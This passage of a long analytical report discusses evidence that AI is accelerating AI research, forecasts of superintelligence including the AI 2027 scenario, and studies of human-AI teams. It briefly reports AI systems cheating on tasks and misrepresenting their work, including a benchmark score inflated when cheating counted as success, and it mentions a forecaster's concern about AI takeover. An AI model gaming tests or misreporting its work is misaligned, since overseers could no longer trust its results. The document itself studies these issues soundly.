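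Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but still thought a figure above 2 was plausible. Small differences matter because Anthropic treats a doubling as a safety threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

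Google also reports, as Chan and colleagues note, that AI plays some part in almost all of its work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Like OpenAI's figures, this describes how much the company uses AI, not how fast its models improve.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. That fits Ord's broad sense of recursive self-improvement, which includes cases where people do nearly all the work.

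Kavukcuoglu's remark does not show that DeepMind's progress has sped up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs increasing research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may now be supplying much of that effort. AI would then be a major cause of progress without making it faster than before. DeepMind has also been releasing models more often, but each release may be a smaller improvement.

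### What AI can and cannot research on its own

The companies' data come mostly from work that people set up and direct. Other tests give AI more of the research process. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This was an early demonstration that AI could connect all the stages of research. But workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and a paper can pass review without helping anyone build better AI.

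AI does very well when the goal is fixed and easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original program is, so developers should not expect a 52-fold speed-up in real training.

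In Anthropic's most ambitious test, agents worked on an AI safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0 percent if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two people reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

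A week's work by two people is also a modest standard of comparison. In a harder test, agents would have to invent a training method as good as a proven one, without being shown that method. Most ideas that human researchers try would probably fail this test too. But the test would be more relevant to the intelligence-explosion argument, because progress in AI depends on finding the few methods that work.

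The evidence on other research tasks is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to intervene.

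In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to choose which of its own results to build on.

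Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent in that test and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar scores on a benchmark index can therefore differ widely in practical research work. METR's estimate for Anthropic also relies on a benchmark index, so the doubling may not extend to the abilities that models lacked in these tests.

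Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says that innovations as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This argument is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research before it can produce great ideas. It is less convincing as a reply to Epoch AI's November test, because ordinary research includes recognising important findings and improving on first attempts.

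AI may instead acquire good judgement as it has acquired other abilities. Anthropic looked for moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 percent of the time. The models were getting better at spotting mistakes, but were still a poor replacement for a researcher whose work was going well.

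### How close is AI to speeding itself up?

In July 2026 Cunningham and colleagues proposed a threshold called self-sustaining acceleration. AI reaches it when its own contribution can keep progress accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. Chan and colleagues consider reaching this threshold necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. They conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached it but that newer systems are probably getting close.

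A company can double its pace of progress and still be below the threshold, because the threshold depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider a gain of 15 percent per point on Epoch AI's index necessary, and they estimate that AI actually adds 9 percent. Over one doubling of training efficiency, these gains compound to about 88 percent and 47 percent.

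On these figures, each doubling of efficiency takes about 88 percent more research than the last, but better AI supplies only 47 percent more. If the company added no people or chips, each doubling would take about 27 percent longer than the one before. If the gain rose to 18 percent per point, each would take about 11 percent less time.

Companies keep adding people and chips, so progress can speed up before AI reaches the threshold. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. Under the formula he uses, that alone increases total research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Faster growth in compute did not produce the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. But even if AI caused most of that acceleration, its help might not be enough to sustain it without continued growth in compute.

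The gain per point would have to rise by about two-thirds to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate before the newest models came out, and it is too rough to show whether the gap will close in months, in years, or not at all. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than they assume, the threshold is higher.

Better estimates would require data that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also calls for more data but warns that it may not settle the disagreement, because optimists and sceptics start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

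Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. If that happens, the public will be able to test only weaker systems than the ones doing the research.

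## Is superintelligence a near-term possibility?

Superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and the evidence for this grew much stronger in 2026. AI now completes some tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and it has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. But it has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. It is still worse than people at work that requires judgement, and nobody knows how long that will last.

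### From minutes to a working week

Much of the case for an early date rests on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of this form to the results:

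chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50 percent time horizon (the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time), and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

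METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year at the slowest of these rates and by a factor of 17 at the fastest. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

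Before that update, Chan and colleagues had extrapolated from the recent trend that AI would complete projects of several months by mid-2028. The newer figures imply an earlier date. Three months of work is 13 working weeks, or 3.7 doublings from one week. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach three-month projects in late 2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, it would do so around the end of 2028. The exact pace therefore matters less than whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects.

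### Superhuman results in mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

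More results followed in November. An AI-generated proof from OpenAI showed that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On the third day of a run, a start-up's AI system proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, announced the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

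These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. In parts of mathematics, it now does better than the best people have done. A superintelligence would have to outperform the best people on essentially all intellectual tasks, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof line by line. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

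The companies' plans are another reason to expect rapid progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Anthropic stated in its November share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Good could only speculate that someone would try to build an ultraintelligent machine. Several of the world's richest companies are now trying, though their plans may fail.

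### What the time horizon leaves out

METR warns against overinterpreting the time horizon. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they resemble work a newly hired contractor could do in the given time rather than an experienced employee's normal day of work. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It considered results above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks.

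Scoring rules can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models were moving through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated the speed-up. But this cannot fully explain it, because the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from one hour to more than five between February and November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months,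 and was above the easier range throughout.

The strongest evidence against near-term superintelligence comes from AI companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. It uses the 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times out of five. For the best models in September, benchmark scores implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, but the internal horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When the benchmark and internal figures are for the same models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

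An 80 percent threshold is a harsh test for everyday work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, AI cannot reach 80 percent however capable it is. Naam discusses this objection, which could explain much of the gap.

For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If real horizons were 33 times shorter than benchmark scores imply but doubled just as often, they would lag by five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam finds that they are falling further behind, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This may be because employees are giving better models harder work. But if the pattern continues, AI will keep passing longer tests without becoming able to run a research project.

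METR's new tasks suggest one reason for the gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Consistency and missing abilities

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, examines a more basic weakness using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 percent. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how badly it can fail.

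Small error rates compound over long projects. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 50-step project only about 22 percent of the time. In practice, agents can test and correct their work; otherwise they could not finish week-long tasks. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Of the errors, 73 percent were failures of visual perception, which matters less for writing code than for running a laboratory or a factory.

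Some critics think such failures reflect a deeper problem with current methods. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that human-like AI would need an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. The errors in visual perception fit his view, but the mathematical proofs count against any version of it in which today's methods cannot produce long chains of original reasoning. The critics' best remaining examples are failures to learn on the job and to recognise a good idea before anyone has tested it.

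In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. An invention first has to become a useful product, and a model that passes a law exam is still far from being able to do a lawyer's job. Organisations then have to change how they work, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

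This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their own systems the day they finish them, so the feedback loop does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with some of their best-known opponents, both sides agreed that AI able to replace people across the board would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but disagreed about whether it would. Kapoor's view had not changed much by November 2026. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure them.

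### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues published their interview study in March 2026. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part: seven from leading AI companies, four who used to work at one, nine academics, three from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profit organisations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI would change AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, which milestones would reveal one, and what companies and governments should do.

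Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often compute constraints. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

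Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Academics replied that companies have to impress investors. People from both groups said that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a career at a university. Both explanations are plausible, so neither group's opinion is strong evidence.

The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Its sample was not random, most invitees did not take part, and people who worry about automated research were probably more likely to accept. The interviews also took place more than a year before METR's latest findings.

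Larger surveys show how uncertain the field is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060. When the 2023 respondents were asked about machines being able to do every occupation, their 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year difference suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025) gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could do years of research in days or weeks.

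### Sixty years of forecasts

Early forecasts of human-level AI underestimated how long it would take. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought the problem of AI would be largely solved within a generation. Vinge's forecast may still prove right. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

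Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

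In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low by March. By November the horizon was about a working week, the top of her range. One of Field and colleagues' participants had guessed in 2025 that the horizon would reach 40 hours after five doublings of about four months each, which would have been in the spring of 2027. AI reached it roughly half a year earlier.

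Some fast forecasts failed too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon at the time was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past.

Simon and Minsky were predicting human-level AI, while the recent forecasters were mostly predicting test results, which improve quickly once developers know how to train for them. Both forecasting records are consistent with AI continuing to beat forecasts on tests while superintelligence arrives later than its advocates expect. But the recent record shows that it is no longer safe to assume AI progress will always take longer than predicted.

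### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario made many predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

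The forecasters have also revised their dates several times, and their forecasts use different milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than stop using AI for research.

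| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| February 2026 | At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
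| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the April change came mainly from METR's data. By August they were warier of the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

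The November change was a response to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent. Their simple extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and so share any errors in those data. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes.

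In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a danger of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Research has sped up without running short of compute for experiments, which is evidence against the most severe bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. Forecasts that go straight from automated research to superintelligence assume that no such shortage will occur.

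The forecast dates for automated research are therefore more credible than those for superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher by 2028 is plausible if judgement improves as quickly as coding has. Superintelligence soon afterwards also requires two things on which no forecast has good data: strong returns to research even with a limited supply of chips, and progress that carries over to fields where nobody can check answers quickly.

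### Is a modest chance enough to justify preparing?

People who think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon can still want governments to prepare for it, just as households insure against fires they don't expect. Chan and colleagues argue along these lines, calling the effects of an intelligence explosion uncertain but wanting policymakers to act in advance because progress could move faster than normal policymaking.

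In its simplest form, the argument compares the cost of preparing with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

expected benefit = chance of the event × size of the harm × share of the harm that preparation prevents

Suppose a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, and that a programme would prevent 1 percent of the harm. The programme is then worth up to $50 billion. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the programme is worth up to $5 billion, which would still pay for a great deal of research and monitoring.

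Critics can reply that a programme with an expected benefit of $50 billion is a poor choice if the same money and attention would do more good spent on vaccines or on the harms AI already causes. Estimates of the share of harm prevented are also mostly guesswork. If nobody knows what superintelligence will look like, early preparations may prove useless, and some could make matters worse. One of Field and colleagues' participants, a scientist at a leading AI company, argued that society might harm itself by banning progress, then reach the feared threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Chan and colleagues also list delayed benefits and the abuse of government powers as possible drawbacks.

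This reply is strongest against expensive measures and against arguments that multiply an enormous harm by a tiny, invented probability. It is weaker against cheap measures when the probability is not tiny, and a panel of experts put the chance of a drastic speed-up of research by 2030 at 23 percent. Requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research would cost little and would help even if progress turned out to be slow, because the reports would show that. Almost all of Field and colleagues' participants favoured such transparency, although they were divided over fixed limits on AI.

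A pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues now call for, needs a stronger case than reporting rules do, because it would delay medical and scientific advances and be hard to enforce across countries. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 can consistently support reporting rules and oppose a pause. If they put the chance at 50 percent, how much harm is possible and how likely a pause is to reduce it matter far more than whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2032.

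## What do people and AI achieve together that neither achieves alone?

In most experiments, people who work with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners alone. A team can beat both partners if they are good at different things and the person can tell when to trust the AI. In chess, such teams beat the best machines for several years, until the machines became so strong that people had little to add. The 2015 letter's claim of unpredictability is about people whose intelligence AI has magnified, so these results bear directly on it.

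### Early plans for amplifying intelligence

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) compared intelligence with physical power. The steam engine greatly increased human power by letting a person direct a large force with a little effort at the controls, and Ashby wanted a machine that would do the same for thought. He regarded intelligence as basically the ability to select, so a person could specify what counts as a solution and leave the machine to search through far more candidates than anyone could examine.

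Ashby repeated a common remark, quoted in TIME's *Science* column, that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". Blind search is hopeless in practice, because trying every string of 20 letters at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. The machine also has to come up with promising candidates. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program, which can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists every good move, but can become better if it compares more alternatives than the programmer could and learns from its successes and failures.

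In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) planned a closer partnership. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He also wanted computers to help people work out which problem to solve, and to do it fast enough to keep up with their thinking. At the time, he complained, someone with a question might spend a day with a programmer and wait until the next week for a calculation that took 47 seconds. WordDisk's *Man Computer Symbiosis* reports one historian's reading that Licklider expected machines to outgrow human direction eventually. Good likewise thought that the symbiosis would last only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine.

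In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as parts of one system. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He argued that if pencils had always been that heavy, people would have written less and thought differently. He also recommended that researchers who build tools for thinking be the first to use them, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This is a feedback loop like the one in Good's argument, except that people take part in every round.

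Vinge took the idea furthest, since he thought amplified people might become superhuman. In the same 1993 essay, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments to find out whether a person using a chess program could play better than the program could alone.

### What experiments on teams have found

AI can help people without the team being worth having. If a person scores 50 on a test, an AI scores 90 and the two together score 80, the AI has helped the person a great deal, but the person has made the result worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, express the difference in two formulas:

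augmentation = team's score − person's score

synergy = team's score − score of the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, human or AI, performed better alone.

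When teams had to choose between fixed options, they did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, average synergy was +0.19, but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Most of the experiments tested decisions, so the overall average may look worse than it would for a typical mix of work.

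It mattered even more which partner was better. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments illustrates this well because the setup and the accuracy of the AI were the same for each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
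| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Both the bird watchers and the people judging reviews could have gained a lot from working with the AI. If the people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one partner would have been right about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. The bird watchers achieved most of the possible gain, but the people judging reviews would have done better if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

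If this explanation is correct, many successful partnerships will become unsuccessful as AI improves and overtakes people at more tasks. Newer evidence fits this prediction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text and images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

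The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show that teams have become worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. The agents may also have made mistakes that people did not catch when they checked 30 papers at each stage.

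Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 collection, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, and in more than 95 percent of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Companies that use AI to write code or run experiments divide the work much more. We may therefore learn little from the averages about the partnerships that matter most for AI research.

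A more basic limitation is that the 2024 analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. If a scientist and an AI together solved a problem that neither could solve alone, the data would not include it, even though it would be the clearest case of synergy. The letter's hopes for ending disease and poverty depend on cases like this. The experiments show that adding a person to an AI usually doesn't improve ordinary work, but they don't rule such cases out.

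### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

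The tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read a detailed description of the trial had also expected AI to save time, forecasting cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The programmers could always choose not to use AI, so the slowdown suggests that they often used it when it didn't help. As with the hotel reviews, the hard part was knowing when to rely on the machine. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, so AI could help them less than it might help a newcomer.

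METR (2026), which ran the first trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

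By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the trial probably underestimated the time saved, and considers the results a poor guide to the real effect.

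Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on people's impressions. In METR's survey in early 2026, the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 estimate covers the period when the first trial found a slowdown, though among different people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

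Some programmers working with AI have recently produced more in a day than a person could alone. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked AI models how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these rough estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they contributed. The estimates don't show how much the people added, because nobody gave the same work to agents alone.

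### How chess teams lost their advantage

Garry Kasparov put Vinge's suggestion into practice in 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue. In his "advanced chess", players consulted a chess program but chose their own moves. Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human player.

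In centaur chess, people contributed mainly by managing the programs. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which program to follow when several disagreed. Kasparov thought a good method for using several programs could make up for weaker chess skills.

The teams' advantage was smaller than their victories suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer program to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and about as many by computers. The freestyle entrants had 85 of the top 100 performances when he ranked them by how often their moves matched the program's. But they had slightly less than their share of the top places when he ranked performances by the average size of the mistakes.

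People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, describes one of his earlier wins. A book and the programs of the time recommended a move that won a pawn but let the opponent block the position and draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the programs to calculate. He writes that such discoveries have become very rare because of newer programs based on neural networks.

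The next world final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because a former champion had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. In the following final, every game finished by August 2026 was a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

The draws do not prove that people add nothing, because no program entered alone. Chess also leaves little room for improvement once both sides play almost perfectly. Science may not have this limit, so people could keep contributing there for longer.

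Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated chess teams to find out what makes a partnership work. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. The average scores below count a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Player or team | Average score |
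|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
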